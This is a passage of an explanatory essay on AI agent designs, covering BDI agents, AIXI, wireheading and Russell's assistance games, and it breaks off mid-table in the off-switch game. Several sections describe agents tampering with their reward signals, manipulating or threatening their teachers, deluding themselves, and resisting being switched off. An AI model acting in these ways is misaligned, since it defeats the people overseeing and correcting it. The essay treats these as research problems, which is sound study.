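The philosopher Michael Bratman's book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) argues that intentions can't be reduced to beliefs and desires. In the panel discussion *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency* (Georgeff, Pell and colleagues), Martha Pollack, who worked with Bratman on a computer design, explains that he started by asking why people bother to form intentions ahead of time if beliefs and desires are enough to choose an action. His answer was that an intention saves us from considering everything we could possibly do.

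Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, use the example of someone who has decided to read a certain book today. She no longer needs to compare reading it with every other way of spending the day, only to work out how to get it, perhaps from the library or a bookshop. She can ignore options that would stop her reading it. Her plan can also be partial. If she means to buy the book but hasn't decided how to pay, spending all her cash at lunch doesn't conflict with the plan, as it would if she had already decided to pay in cash.

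Their proposed agent has a filter that removes options that conflict with its existing plans. Some options are important enough to override the filter, and the agent then weighs them against what it had meant to do. This gives five cases:

| New option | Overrides the filter? | What happens | With hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conflicts with a plan | Yes | The agent thinks and changes its plan | The thinking was useful |
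| Conflicts with a plan | Yes | The agent thinks and keeps its plan | The thinking was wasted |
| Conflicts with a plan | No | The agent carries on | Thinking would have changed nothing |
| Conflicts with a plan | No | The agent carries on | It missed a better option |
| Fits its plans | Not needed | The agent considers the option | |

If a designer makes the override easier to trigger, the agent will miss fewer chances but waste more time thinking. Even useful thinking takes time the agent could have spent on something else. In the fourth case, the agent doesn't take the new option even though its own beliefs and desires favour it.

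### The loop

Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, of the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute in Melbourne, developed the best-known version of this design, the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. Its beliefs are just the information it stores about its surroundings, which could be held in a single variable or a database. Its desires are its information about what to bring about, and its intentions are the courses of action it has committed to.

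Georgeff explains in the panel discussion why an agent should store the desire as well as the plan. Someone who misses a train can find another way to travel because they remember where they were going. A conventional program keeps no record of what each task is for, so it can't recover from a failure unless a programmer foresaw it.

The agent goes round a loop. Suppose that one such agent manages an aircraft due to land at 19:00, and the headwind gets stronger:

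1. It takes in the new events, here a wind report, and updates its beliefs. The aircraft will now be late.
2. It generates options, such as asking the pilot to fly faster or giving the aircraft a shorter path.
3. It deliberates, and chooses one or more of them.
4. It commits itself by adding what it chose to its intentions.
5. If an intention calls for an action now, it acts, for example by sending the pilot an instruction.
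6. It collects any events that happened in the meantime.
7. It drops desires and intentions that it has achieved, and those that have become impossible.

Rao and Georgeff say that no computer could run the ideal version of this loop, because the agent would have to work out everything that follows logically from its beliefs. Their practical version simplifies the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), a 1980s program that engineers used to diagnose faults on the space shuttle, among other things. The simplified version stores only plain facts about the present, with no "or" or "if". People write its library of plans in advance, whereas STRIPS built plans from single actions. Each plan lists an event that triggers it, a condition that must hold, and a body of actions and subgoals. The system can have several intentions under way at once, with some waiting for something to happen.

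The ready-made plans made these systems quick to change. Rao and Georgeff report that changing the pilots' tactics in an air-combat simulation had taken two months when the tactics were rules in the programming language FORTRAN, but took less than a day once they were plans.

The air-traffic system OASIS was on trial at Sydney airport in 1995, receiving live radar data. It had an agent for each arriving aircraft, plus others that modelled the wind, checked flight paths, coordinated the rest and decided the landing order, for a total of up to seventy or eighty agents at a time. Once the sequencing agent had chosen an order, it kept that order until every aircraft had landed or the next one could no longer arrive on time. If the wind changed but all the aircraft could still make their landing times, the agent didn't recalculate, even though a better order might have become available.

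### From a decision tree to possible worlds

Rao and Georgeff wanted to connect their agents firmly to decision theory, so they showed how to turn a decision tree into beliefs, desires and intentions. In the first version of the umbrella example, the chance of rain is 50%. The tree has a choice, to take the umbrella or leave it, and a chance event, the weather. Taking the umbrella has a payoff of 8 if it rains and 6 if it stays dry, while leaving it has payoffs of 0 and 10.

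The first step removes the chance event by making a separate copy of the tree for each way it could turn out. This leaves two possible worlds, a wet one and a dry one, and each contains only the choice. The probabilities now belong to the worlds and the payoffs belong to the paths through them, so the two can go to different places:

- The belief-accessible worlds are the worlds the agent thinks possible. They carry the probabilities, 0.5 for each.
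- The desire-accessible worlds are the same two worlds with the payoffs on their paths. Paths worth nothing can go, so leaving the umbrella disappears from the wet world.
- The intention-accessible worlds keep only the path the agent has chosen. Taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, so both worlds now contain only "take the umbrella".

The split between beliefs and desires therefore comes from decision theory, as does its weakness. The other description of the umbrella-carrier would give different belief-accessible worlds but the same intentions.

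Rao and Georgeff then dropped the numbers, since designers often can't estimate them well. In their logic, an agent either believes something or doesn't, and either desires it or doesn't. This makes the logic easier to use, but the agent loses its common scale for weighing one desire against another.

### When to give up

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, define three ways of being committed to an intention. They also distinguish goals from desires. Desires can conflict, but goals are a consistent selection of them that the agent believes it could achieve. Suppose the delivery robot intends to get a parcel to room 214:

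| Commitment | Keeps the intention until | Builders wall up room 214 | The customer cancels, and the robot drops the goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blind | It believes it has succeeded | Keeps trying | Delivers anyway |
| Single-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes it can | Gives up | Delivers anyway |
| Open-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or success is no longer one of its goals | Gives up | Gives up |

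The open-minded robot gives up when the room is walled up because an agent can't have a goal it believes to be impossible.

Cohen and Levesque had already defined commitment by when an agent may drop a goal. *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (1990) builds intentions out of beliefs and persistent goals, which an agent keeps until it believes that it has achieved them or never will. Cohen and Levesque call an agent "fanatically" committed if these are its only reasons for stopping. A "relativized" commitment adds a further reason, so a robot could intend to deliver the parcel only as long as it believes the customer wants it. Rao and Georgeff, by contrast, treat intentions as basic, like beliefs and goals.

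Rao and Georgeff assume that an agent eventually gives up every intention. A blindly committed robot may give up its intention only when it believes it has succeeded, so it is certain to end up believing that it has succeeded. They point out that this result holds whether or not the robot acts on its intentions. To prove that the parcel actually arrives, they need to assume that the robot's beliefs about it are true, and they admit that real agents would find this condition hard to meet.

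They also describe an agent that is open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means. It may change its goal, but once it has committed to a way of getting there, it won't reconsider that way while it still looks possible. This is nearly the reverse of the fixed-objective picture, in which the end never changes and the agent switches means whenever that helps.

### How often should an agent reconsider?

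In 1990, Pollack and Marc Ringuette described the Tileworld, a simulated grid on which a robot pushes tiles into holes and avoids obstacles. Holes appear and disappear while the robot works, at a rate the experimenter controls. David Kinny and Georgeff used a simplified version in 1991 to compare a cautious robot, which replanned at every change, with a bold one, which kept to its plan except at crucial moments. The bold robot collected points more efficiently. In Georgeff's account, a robot that never replanned also beat the cautious one when the world changed slowly, but did much worse when it changed quickly.

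Pollack repeated the comparison in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, using a richer Tileworld where robots also had to refuel and build stockpiles of tiles, so that different kinds of goal competed. Her team tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, running each combination 51 times with 80,000 time steps per run. A time step is the time the robot takes to move one square. The least committed robot stopped to consider every change it noticed, while the most committed one seldom reconsidered until it had finished its plan.

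More committed robots tended to score higher. The most committed robot's advantage over the least committed was modest but statistically significant at every rate of change except the slowest and the fastest. The advantage grew as the world changed faster, peaked and then shrank, though the most committed robot never had a lower average score. Past a certain point, extra commitment made no difference.

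Pollack explains the peak by two effects that grow as the world changes faster. In a slow world, there are few new options and plenty of time to think about them, so ignoring them helps little. As changes come faster, thinking about each option hurts performance more. But missing a good option also hurts more, because a robot in a fast world can finish only a small share of its tasks. In the fastest world, both robots did badly.

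The Tileworld is deliberately artificial, so we can't infer much about airports from the exact location of the peak. The experiments support Bratman's main point that an agent with limited time can do better by its own standards if it doesn't keep consulting them. This advantage exists only because thinking takes time. Otherwise, the cautious robot could consider every change and lose nothing.

### What persists

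BDI agents separate beliefs from desires more visibly than any other design discussed so far, because the program stores them in different places. The separation is less clean in the plan library. An aircraft in OASIS could often make its landing time in several ways, including flying low at full speed, but its agent's plans included only the routes that used the least fuel. The preference for saving fuel was therefore built into the agent's plans, and if an airline stopped caring about fuel, someone would have to write new ones.

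These agents can have several desires, and the desires can change. Rao and Georgeff give the example of a system that has to land one aircraft at 19:00, land another at 19:01 and get as many aircraft as possible onto the runway. It may not be able to do all three. Requests arrive, and the agent drops them when they are finished or can't be achieved. The plan is the main thing that persists from one moment to the next, and it can keep the agent from acting on a desire it would otherwise have pursued.

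The general belief-desire-intention design doesn't require a fixed objective, though a particular agent can have one. The sequencing agent in OASIS always aimed to land every aircraft safely and in the best order, and no wind report ever changed that. Somebody who holds the fixed-objective picture could therefore argue that the real objective is in the code that deliberates. This is a fair description of OASIS, but its designers chose that objective for that application. Pollack stresses that in PRS the programmer decides how beliefs, desires and intentions affect one another. A programmer could write in one permanent goal that outranks everything else, or let every goal come from outside.

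The goals aren't open-ended by default. The loop removes goals the agent has achieved, and the assumption that every intention ends applies even to goals of keeping something as it is, though Rao and Georgeff say a designer could exempt those. A BDI agent also doesn't need a goal about every effect of its actions. In their logic, a patient can intend to have a tooth filled and be certain it will hurt without having pain as a goal.

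### Language models

In the 1990s, the panel's organisers listed the lack of any provision for learning as a weakness of the BDI design. People had to write the plans, and the agent couldn't improve them. Language models can supply much of what the plan library used to contain, which is one reason agents have become popular again.

Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, argues that much of what people now call "agentic AI" is the older idea of an intelligent agent under a new name, and that builders are ignoring decades of work on agents, including the BDI design. He wants them to use that work in language-model agents, especially its communication standards and its methods for negotiation and trust.

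The resemblance is easy to see in agents that do long tasks, such as writing software. Many write a to-do list, tick off the steps and revise the list when something fails, so the list serves as an intention. But the user's request, the facts the agent has found and the list are usually all text in the same prompt, whereas PRS kept its desires in a separate store where a programmer could look them up. In a language-model agent, the request is easy to find and replace, but whatever the model learned to aim for in training isn't written down anywhere.

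## Does AIXI, the idealised optimal agent, keep its goal apart from its world model?

Most of the designs so far needed a person to supply something about the task, such as the rules of chess or a library of plans. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described an agent that needs no such help, given unlimited computing power. He called it AIXI ("XI" is the Greek letter ξ, his symbol for the agent's beliefs) and gave the full theory in a 2005 book. Hutter (2003) explains in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that designers seldom know in advance either an agent's environment or the utility function it should have. AIXI is meant to work despite both kinds of ignorance, which affects where its goal ends up.

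### Building the formula

In each cycle, AIXI takes an action a, and its environment returns an observation o and a reward r. Rewards can be rare. In chess, the agent might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 the rest of the time. The agent runs for m cycles and tries to maximise its total reward.

To plan, it needs to know how the environment will respond. Hutter treats an environment as a computer program q, which takes in the agent's actions and puts out observations and rewards. AIXI starts with every possible program and discards each one whose output doesn't match what has happened so far. (Noisy environments need no special treatment, because a mixture of predictable programs can represent them.)

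Infinitely many programs always remain, so AIXI weights them. A program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, the chance of writing it by tossing a coin for each bit. Every extra bit halves the weight, so a program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight. Ray Solomonoff introduced this weighting in the 1960s to predict sequences, and it makes precise the old advice to prefer simple explanations.

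Finally, AIXI looks ahead as a chess program does, except that it averages over the environment's possible responses. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

aₖ = argmax over aₖ of Σ … max over aₘ of Σ [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ 2^−ℓ(q)

The last sum covers every program q that would produce a given sequence of observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions. The other sums cover the possible observations and rewards in each cycle from the present one, k, to m. "Argmax" picks the action with the highest result.

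### Two programs

Suppose only two programs fit the history, one of 2 bits and one of 3 bits, and the agent has one cycle left. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/8. Dividing each weight by the total, 3/8, gives probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3.

| | Shorter program (2/3) | Longer program (1/3) | Expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action A | 4 | 0 | 2.67 |
| Action B | 0 | 10 | 3.33 |

AIXI takes action B, even though the longer program, which makes B look better, is probably wrong. If AIXI had more cycles left and B gave no reward, that program would no longer fit the history, and AIXI would take A from then on.

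The formula also gives AIXI a reason to experiment, without a separate rule for exploring. Suppose both programs predict a reward of 4 for A and disagree only about whether B gives 10 or nothing. With one cycle left, A is better, with an expected reward of 4 against 3.33 for B. With two cycles left, taking A twice gives 8. Trying B first gives 20 if the longer program is right, and 0 followed by 4 if it is wrong, for an expected total of 9.33. AIXI therefore tries B first, much as the monkey thumped the box before climbing on it.

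### Where is the goal?

The sum rₖ + … + rₘ seems to express AIXI's goal. It never changes, and someone could replace it without changing the rest of the formula. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) mentions AIXI's "twin sister", which has the same beliefs but minimises its total reward. By this test, AIXI's goal is as separate as the goal in Shannon's full search, where someone could swap the scores for winning and losing.

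But the sum contains nothing about parcels, rooms or chess. The rules for earning reward are in the programs, mixed in with everything else about the environment. "Action B pays 10" was a hypothesis with a probability of one third, and a single trial could refute it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, describes AIXI in this way. AIXI's hypotheses about the world include all computable reward functions, and the rewards it receives give it partial information about its task.

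A delivery robot run by AIXI would contain no delivery address. To send it to room 309, somebody would have to start rewarding deliveries there, and the robot would have to learn this. In a Markov decision process, the designer writes the reward function and the transition probabilities separately. The programs AIXI uses to model its environment output observations and rewards in a single stream, and need not have any part that corresponds to a reward function. *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) criticises AIXI because its values are only predicted rewards, and its model of the environment has no states to which anyone could attach a value.

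Hutter deliberately had the rewards come from outside the agent. He expected people to be its environment, and wrote that "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". But a reward signal can fail to match what people meant to reward. Suppose customers press a green button when their parcel arrives, and the button sends the robot its reward. Two programs that model the world fit this history. In one, parcels in the right room earn reward, and in the other, button presses do. Their predictions differ only for the case where the robot presses the button itself. An AIXI robot may well have reason to try, and if pressing the button brings reward, it no longer has reason to care about parcels. Hutter lists manipulating or threatening a teacher among the behaviours that researchers should study before releasing such a robot. He thought AIXI probably wouldn't take drugs, meaning interfere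 with its own reward system, because it would lose too much reward by dying early.

AIXI has the other features of the fixed-objective picture more completely than any earlier design. Its formula picks every action by a single number, with no opening book or bumper switch to choose actions instead. The environment can be any program, so the rewards can depend on anything in the world. Completing a task such as a delivery doesn't end AIXI's work, since there may be more reward to get until the last cycle. These features help explain why AIXI often appears in arguments about dangerous AI.

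### Giving the agent a utility function

One response is to put the content of the goal inside the agent. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed replacing the incoming reward with a utility function that the agent applies to its predicted observations. Demski and Garrabrant contrast these observation-utility agents with reward agents in *Embedded Agency* (2019). If a reward agent expects a jammed button to send it reward for ever, it rates that future very highly. An observation-utility agent judges the same future by its current utility function, which may give a jammed button no value.

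This only works if the utility function depends on the right things. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) describes an argument by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, also from 2011, about a "delusion box" that lets an agent replace its own observations with any others it likes. Say rewards run from 0 to 1, and the agent averages 0.7 without the box. If the box exists with probability p, the expected reward from using it is at least p, because the box can supply a reward of 1 every time. The expected reward from leaving it alone is at most 0.7p + (1 − p). Using the box is therefore better once p is above about 0.77, and exploring can make the agent more confident that the box exists.

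Ring and Orseau made a similar argument about an agent whose own goal is written as a test on its observations. If the test is whether the camera shows a parcel in room 214, a picture of a parcel in room 214 passes. The agent cheats even though its goal is internal, because the goal concerns what it sees. Of the four kinds of agent they considered, only the one that seeks knowledge would not consistently use the box.

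Hibbard's remedy has two steps. The agent first infers a model of the environment, then computes utility from the state of that model. He compares this with his feelings about his dogs, who were out of sight while he wrote. He believed they were resting in the kitchen, and it was their actual welfare that he cared about, so he had reason to avoid anything that would mislead him about it. In his test case, the environment has three on-off variables, and the agent sees two of them. It scores a point whenever its guess matches the third. It can overwrite what it sees, but the variables depart from their pattern one time in a hundred, so an agent that blinds itself soon loses track of the hidden one. It therefore leaves its observations alone. (In a perfectly predictable environment, an agent that had already learned the pattern would lose nothing by blinding itself.)

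*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) similarly concludes that an agent that maximises reward can get the maximum by deluding itself, while an agent whose utility depends only on the real state of the world gains nothing directly from doing so. The paper also identifies a less direct kind of cheating, in which an agent that is still learning its utility function tampers with the evidence to make it favour a function that is easier to satisfy.

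Hibbard's remedy makes the goal depend on the world model again. The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so the function can't name any part of the model. It has to be a description, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy", and the agent has to find something in its model that fits. If nothing fits, the agent fails or keeps looking. Someone can replace the goal just by writing a new description, but if the agent revises or replaces its model, the old description may come to fit something else.

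Hibbard also proved, under some standard assumptions, that an agent like this won't rewrite its own utility function when it has the chance, since it would judge the rewrite by its current function.

### Any utility function?

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives the most general treatment so far. It keeps AIXI's weighted programs but replaces the total reward with a utility function on whole histories of actions and observations. In this version, the agent's beliefs and its utility function are separate. It also covers Hibbard's agents, since a model inferred from the history is itself a function of the history.

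They require the utility function to be continuous, which means that two histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. Without this condition there may be no best policy. Suppose a button works only once, and pressing it in cycle t gives a utility of 1 − 1/t. Pressing it eventually is better than never pressing it, but waiting one more cycle is always better than pressing it now.

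A harder problem is that some of AIXI's programs stop producing output partway through, and no method can exclude them all in advance. The usual interpretation is that the agent dies and gets no reward from then on. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which one action earns a reward of 1 in every cycle, and a riskier action earns 2 but has an even chance of killing the agent first. If the first cycle has a weight of 1/2 and each later cycle has half the weight of the one before, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3.

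Subtracting 3 from both payments changes them to −2 for the safe action and −1 for the risky one. Playing safe is then worth −2 and taking the risk is worth −1/3, so the risky policy is better. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, adding the same number to every outcome's utility changes no choices. Here the shift applies to each payment, and a dead agent receives fewer payments, so dying avoids some of the negative ones. A designer who uses a general utility function has to decide explicitly how good or bad it is for the history to stop at each point. Wyeth and Hutter also explore a different interpretation, in which a program that stops makes no prediction about what comes next. The agent then assumes the worst of the possibilities that remain.

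### Outside the world

Nobody can run AIXI, because it would need to know which programs fit the history, and some programs run for ever without producing anything. Hutter's formula is only "limit-computable", meaning that a computer could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, but with no way to tell that it has settled. Hutter also designed AIXItl, a version that considers only programs up to l bits long and gives each of them t steps per cycle. Its computing time grows as t × 2^l, so allowing programs of 100 bits would multiply the work by about 10³⁰. More practical approximations have learned to play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man without being given the rules.

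AIXI models possible worlds as computable programs, and AIXI itself isn't computable, so it can't be part of any world it considers. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to Alexei, a video game player who sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and nothing in the game can change how he thinks. They contrast him with Emmy, who lives inside the environment she is trying to affect. She is smaller than her world, so she can't store an exact model of it, and she is made of the same stuff as everything else in it.

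AIXI's objective never changes, but only because the formula places the agent where nothing can reach it. A real robot keeps its reward counter on a chip that builders can drill through, another program can overwrite, and the robot itself can reach by opening a panel. Under Hibbard's theorem about self-modification, an agent has a reason to protect its utility function, but accidents can still change the function.

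Putting an agent into its own world model is difficult. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent choosing between a $5 note and a $10 note. If it can predict with certainty that it will take the $10, the probability that it takes the $5 is zero, and the usual formula for the expected value of taking the $5 divides zero by zero. They also show that an agent that reasons by proofs can end up taking the $5. If it could prove that taking the $10 gets it nothing, it would take the $5, and the statement about the $10 would then be true simply because the agent never takes the $10. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, makes this circular reasoning a valid proof.

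Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study the simplest attempt to repair AIXI, an agent that treats its own actions as part of the sequence it has to predict. They prove that if an adversary chooses the actions, the agent can fail to learn even an environment that only repeats each action back to it. They leave open whether an agent that chose its own actions would ever produce such a sequence. They prefer a version that uses "reflective oracles", a mathematical device that lets an agent consider worlds containing agents like itself, though this version still assumes unlimited computing power.

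*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on reflective oracles to define agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. This can change what an agent does even when its goal stays the same. In one standard puzzle, two identical agents must each choose whether to cooperate. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both refuse. An agent outside the world treats its copy's choice as given and refuses, while an agent that counts its own choice as evidence about what its copy will do can cooperate.

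### The choice of prior

Hutter presented AIXI as "parameter-free" and as the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but it still requires choosing a programming language, or more exactly a universal machine, which determines how long each program is. For prediction this choice hardly matters, because changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter proved that this guarantee does not extend to an agent that acts.

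Their main example is a "dogmatic" prior (a prior is the set of weights an agent starts with). For any computable policy, such as waiting in the lobby, there is a hypothetical world that behaves normally as long as the robot follows the policy and gives no reward ever again once it deviates. Some universal machine makes the program for this world so short that it gets ten times the weight of all the ordinary hypotheses together. If rewards run from 0 to 1, leaving the lobby then has an expected value of at most 1/11, or about 0.09. A robot that expects 0.2 from waiting will stay, even if room 214 would give a reward of 1 every time.

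Experience can't correct this mistake. As long as the robot waits, the dogmatic hypothesis and the ordinary ones predict the same things, so their relative weights never change. Leike and Hutter show that, with a finite lifetime, every policy has a prior that makes it the only optimal policy. Armstrong and Mindermann found that any behaviour fits some combination of a goal and a way of planning. For AIXI, any behaviour fits some set of initial beliefs even when the goal and the way of planning are fixed.

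The result also weakens an earlier argument for AIXI, a proof that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy has this property, because for any policy there is an environment that rewards exactly what that policy does and gives less reward for anything else.

They regard these priors as unnatural, and nobody would choose one on purpose. But there is no accepted definition of a natural prior, and one serious attempt to find one ended in a proof that its method couldn't work. More exploration would help the agent escape bad priors, but the agent would sometimes try things it has good reason to think are disastrous. AIXItl has a similar weakness. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) constructs a prior under which AIXItl never acts.

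### Acting well without a world model

Until recently, every agent proved optimal in such general environments used an explicit model of its environment, as AIXI does. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, February 2026) describes one that doesn't, called AIQI, for Universal AI with Q-Induction.

AIXI's programs predict what the environment will do, while AIQI's hypotheses predict returns, meaning the total of future rewards, with later ones counting for less. For each possible action, AIQI uses the history so far to predict the return if it takes that action and then behaves as usual. It takes the action with the highest predicted return, but occasionally acts at random. It never simulates the environment or plans more than one step ahead. The method resembles Q-learning, except that it uses the whole history rather than only the present state.

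Suppose we want AIQI to end up within 0.1 of the best possible value on a scale from 0 to 1, and each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Kim and Lee's conditions are then met if it acts at random one time in a thousand and adds up its rewards over 66 cycles. The agent can't calculate a 66-cycle return until 66 cycles have passed, so its latest returns are always missing. Kim and Lee solve this by using 104 predictors in turn, each of which learns only from the returns at every 104th cycle.

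In every environment the theory covers, AIQI's expected return provably comes within the chosen margin of the best possible eventually and stays there. AIXI doesn't have this guarantee, because it can stop exploring too soon. The proof requires a "grain of truth", meaning that AIQI's hypotheses must include the correct one about its own returns. This is hard to satisfy because those returns depend on AIQI's actions, which depend on its hypotheses. Reflective oracles can satisfy it, but no ordinary computer can run them. The theorem also doesn't limit how long AIQI may take to reach the margin.

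AIXI has one advantage over AIQI, which is that it can learn more from another agent's history. Suppose a robot inherits the records of a clumsy predecessor that often turned left and then dropped the parcel. An AIXI robot can use the records to learn the layout of the building, and plan a left turn without dropping the parcel. An AIQI robot may learn only that left turns end badly, because it predicts returns for the behaviour that produced the records. Kim and Lee prove that in some cases AIXI would learn to act optimally from another agent's history and AIQI would not.

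An ideal agent therefore doesn't need a separate world model, at least if "ideal" means nearly optimal in the long run. It may still need the same information in some other form. AIQI's hypotheses can be arbitrarily complicated functions of the history, and the best way to predict returns in a complicated building may be to work out where the corridors go. The design allows this but doesn't provide a part that someone could remove and use to find out where a left turn leads. Richens and Everitt's theorem about adaptable agents has a different requirement: the agent must choose well under every change to its surroundings as soon as it is told of the change. AIQI may take arbitrarily long to adjust.

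AIQI also has no separate goal that anyone could replace. If someone gives Wyeth and Hutter's version of AIXI a new utility function, it can immediately plan for the new goal using everything it has learned about the world. AIQI, like the Q-learner in the lobby, would have to learn again from new rewards.

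## Why did the leading AI textbook adopt fixed objectives and later reject them?

Most students learn what an agent is from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* (Wright and Sparks, 2023) describes it as the standard textbook in most introductory AI courses. The second chapter of the first edition, *Intelligent Agents* (Russell and Norvig, 1995), arranged most of the earlier designs into four levels of agent, with an automated taxi as the main example.

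| Agent | What it has | What the taxi can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple reflex | If-then rules about what it perceives now | Brake when the car in front shows its brake lights |
| Reflex with internal state | Also a memory, and knowledge of how the world changes and what its own actions do | Keep track of a car it saw in the mirror a moment ago |
| Goal-based | Also a description of desirable situations | Turn left because the passenger's destination is that way |
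| Utility-based | Also a number for how desirable each situation is | Accept a slightly longer trip because it is safer |

The reason for giving an agent a goal is flexibility. When it starts to rain, a goal-based taxi can adjust its driving just by updating its estimate of how well its brakes work. With a reflex taxi, somebody has to rewrite many rules, much as the delivery robot with printed directions needed a new sheet for each new room.

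### Who sets the standard?

Russell and Norvig judged an agent by a standard separate from the agent itself, the performance measure, which "we as outside observers" establish. They considered asking the agent how pleased it was with its own work, but some agents couldn't answer and others would fool themselves. For a vacuum cleaner, the measure might be the amount of dirt it cleans up in eight hours, perhaps with deductions for electricity and noise. A rational agent does whatever it can expect to score best on the measure, given what it has perceived and what it knows.

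An agent can be rational in this sense without containing a goal. Russell and Norvig treat an ordinary clock as a very simple agent that does the right thing by moving its hands. In a footnote, they add that goals "do not necessarily have to be represented within the agent", because they only describe how we will judge it.

But the book's vocabulary made the two easy to confuse. In its descriptions of tasks, "goals" means the performance measure, so a refinery controller's goals are purity, yield and safety, regardless of what is inside the controller. In the diagram of a goal-based agent, "Goals" is a component of the agent. Russell and Norvig also wrote that any rational agent "can be described as possessing a utility function", then moved straight to agents that have an explicit one. Doyle had warned about this step a few years earlier. Russell and Norvig themselves knew the difference,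 since their first exercise asks students to explain how a performance measure differs from a utility function.

Engineers also have a practical reason to merge them. The most direct way to build an agent that scores well on a measure is to write the measure into the agent and let it plan. Any mistake in the measure then becomes a mistake in the agent's objective.

Much of the field thought of agents this way. Wooldridge, Bagoly and colleagues (2025) recall in *Fetch.ai* that by the mid-1990s researchers were defining AI itself as building agents that independently pursue the preferences people delegate to them.

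### The best program for the machine

Russell had already worked on a definition of a good agent that leaves the objective outside it. Thinking takes time, so no real machine can always work out the best action. In *Do the Right Thing* (1991), he and Eric Wefald studied how an agent should use limited computing time, and this line of work led to a standard called bounded optimality. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better on average in the same surroundings:

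best program = the program p, among all those that machine M can run, with the highest expected U when M runs p

Suppose one program for the delivery robot plans every route and delivers 30 parcels an hour, all to the right room. Another follows simple rules and delivers 40, but takes 3 of them to the wrong room. If a correct delivery earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 2, the planner scores 30 and the rule-following program scores 37 − 6 = 31, which is better. On a faster computer, the planner might deliver 36 parcels an hour and score higher.

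Whoever compares the programs uses the utility function U to score them, and the program that scores best may not contain U or any goal at all. But someone still has to write down the right U, and Russell later came to think people usually can't.

### The change of mind

The first edition contained an early form of the problem. In another footnote about the vacuum cleaner, Russell and Norvig warned that "you often get what you ask for". If we measure a clever agent by how much dirt it cleans up, it might bring in a load of dirt each morning and clean it up again. We really want to measure how clean the floor is, which is harder.

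By the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (2020) saw this problem as a reason to replace the whole framework. In the new introduction, they call it the "standard model" and write that it is "probably not the right model in the long run", because it assumes that we will give the machine a fully specified objective. Chess and route-finding have built-in objectives, but most real tasks don't. According to Wright and Sparks, Russell and Norvig revised the textbook to match Russell's book for general readers, *Human Compatible* (2019).

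Russell calls this the King Midas problem. Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, got his wish and starved. Wooldridge and colleagues give an everyday example of how much a request leaves out. A human assistant booking a flight from London to Delhi knows without being told that saving £10 isn't worth a nine-hour stopover in Moscow. They think language models have gone a long way towards solving this problem because the models can capture the nuances of what people ask for.

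A poor objective matters more when the machine is capable. A vacuum cleaner that dumps dirt on the floor is a nuisance that someone can unplug, but almost any objective gives a capable machine a reason to avoid being unplugged. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". (Others had made similar warnings before him.)

Russell thinks the mistake came from taking a definition of intelligence that suits people and applying it to machines. People are entitled to pursue their own objectives, so it makes sense to call them intelligent when they do it well, but machines should pursue ours. He also finds it odd that AI researchers accepted in the 1980s that a machine would be uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of its actions, but mostly went on assuming that it would know its objective exactly.

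*Human Compatible* proposes three principles instead:

- The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
- The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
- Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

### Assistance games

The assistance game expresses these principles mathematically. It has two players, a human and a robot, who get the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). The reward depends on the state, the human's action, the robot's action and a parameter θ that stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value, which it updates as it watches the human act.

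A delivery robot in an assistance game is uncertain where the customer wants the parcel, rather than having a fixed destination. It might give room 214 a probability of 0.7 and room 309 a probability of 0.3, then revise these when the customer walks towards 309. An AIXI robot might press the green button that customers use to confirm a delivery, but this robot has no reason to. Its reward depends on whether the customer wanted the parcel there, and it learns nothing about that by pressing the button itself.

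Uncertainty about θ would make no difference if the robot could never learn more about it. The robot could then maximise the average of the possible reward functions, which is the standard model again. For the uncertainty to matter, the robot has to be able to learn from what the human does.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, 2016) uses a very small assistance game to study whether a robot would let someone switch it off. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human it doesn't know. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

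Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to the human and 0.4 to it being worth −10, and the human knows which value is correct.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
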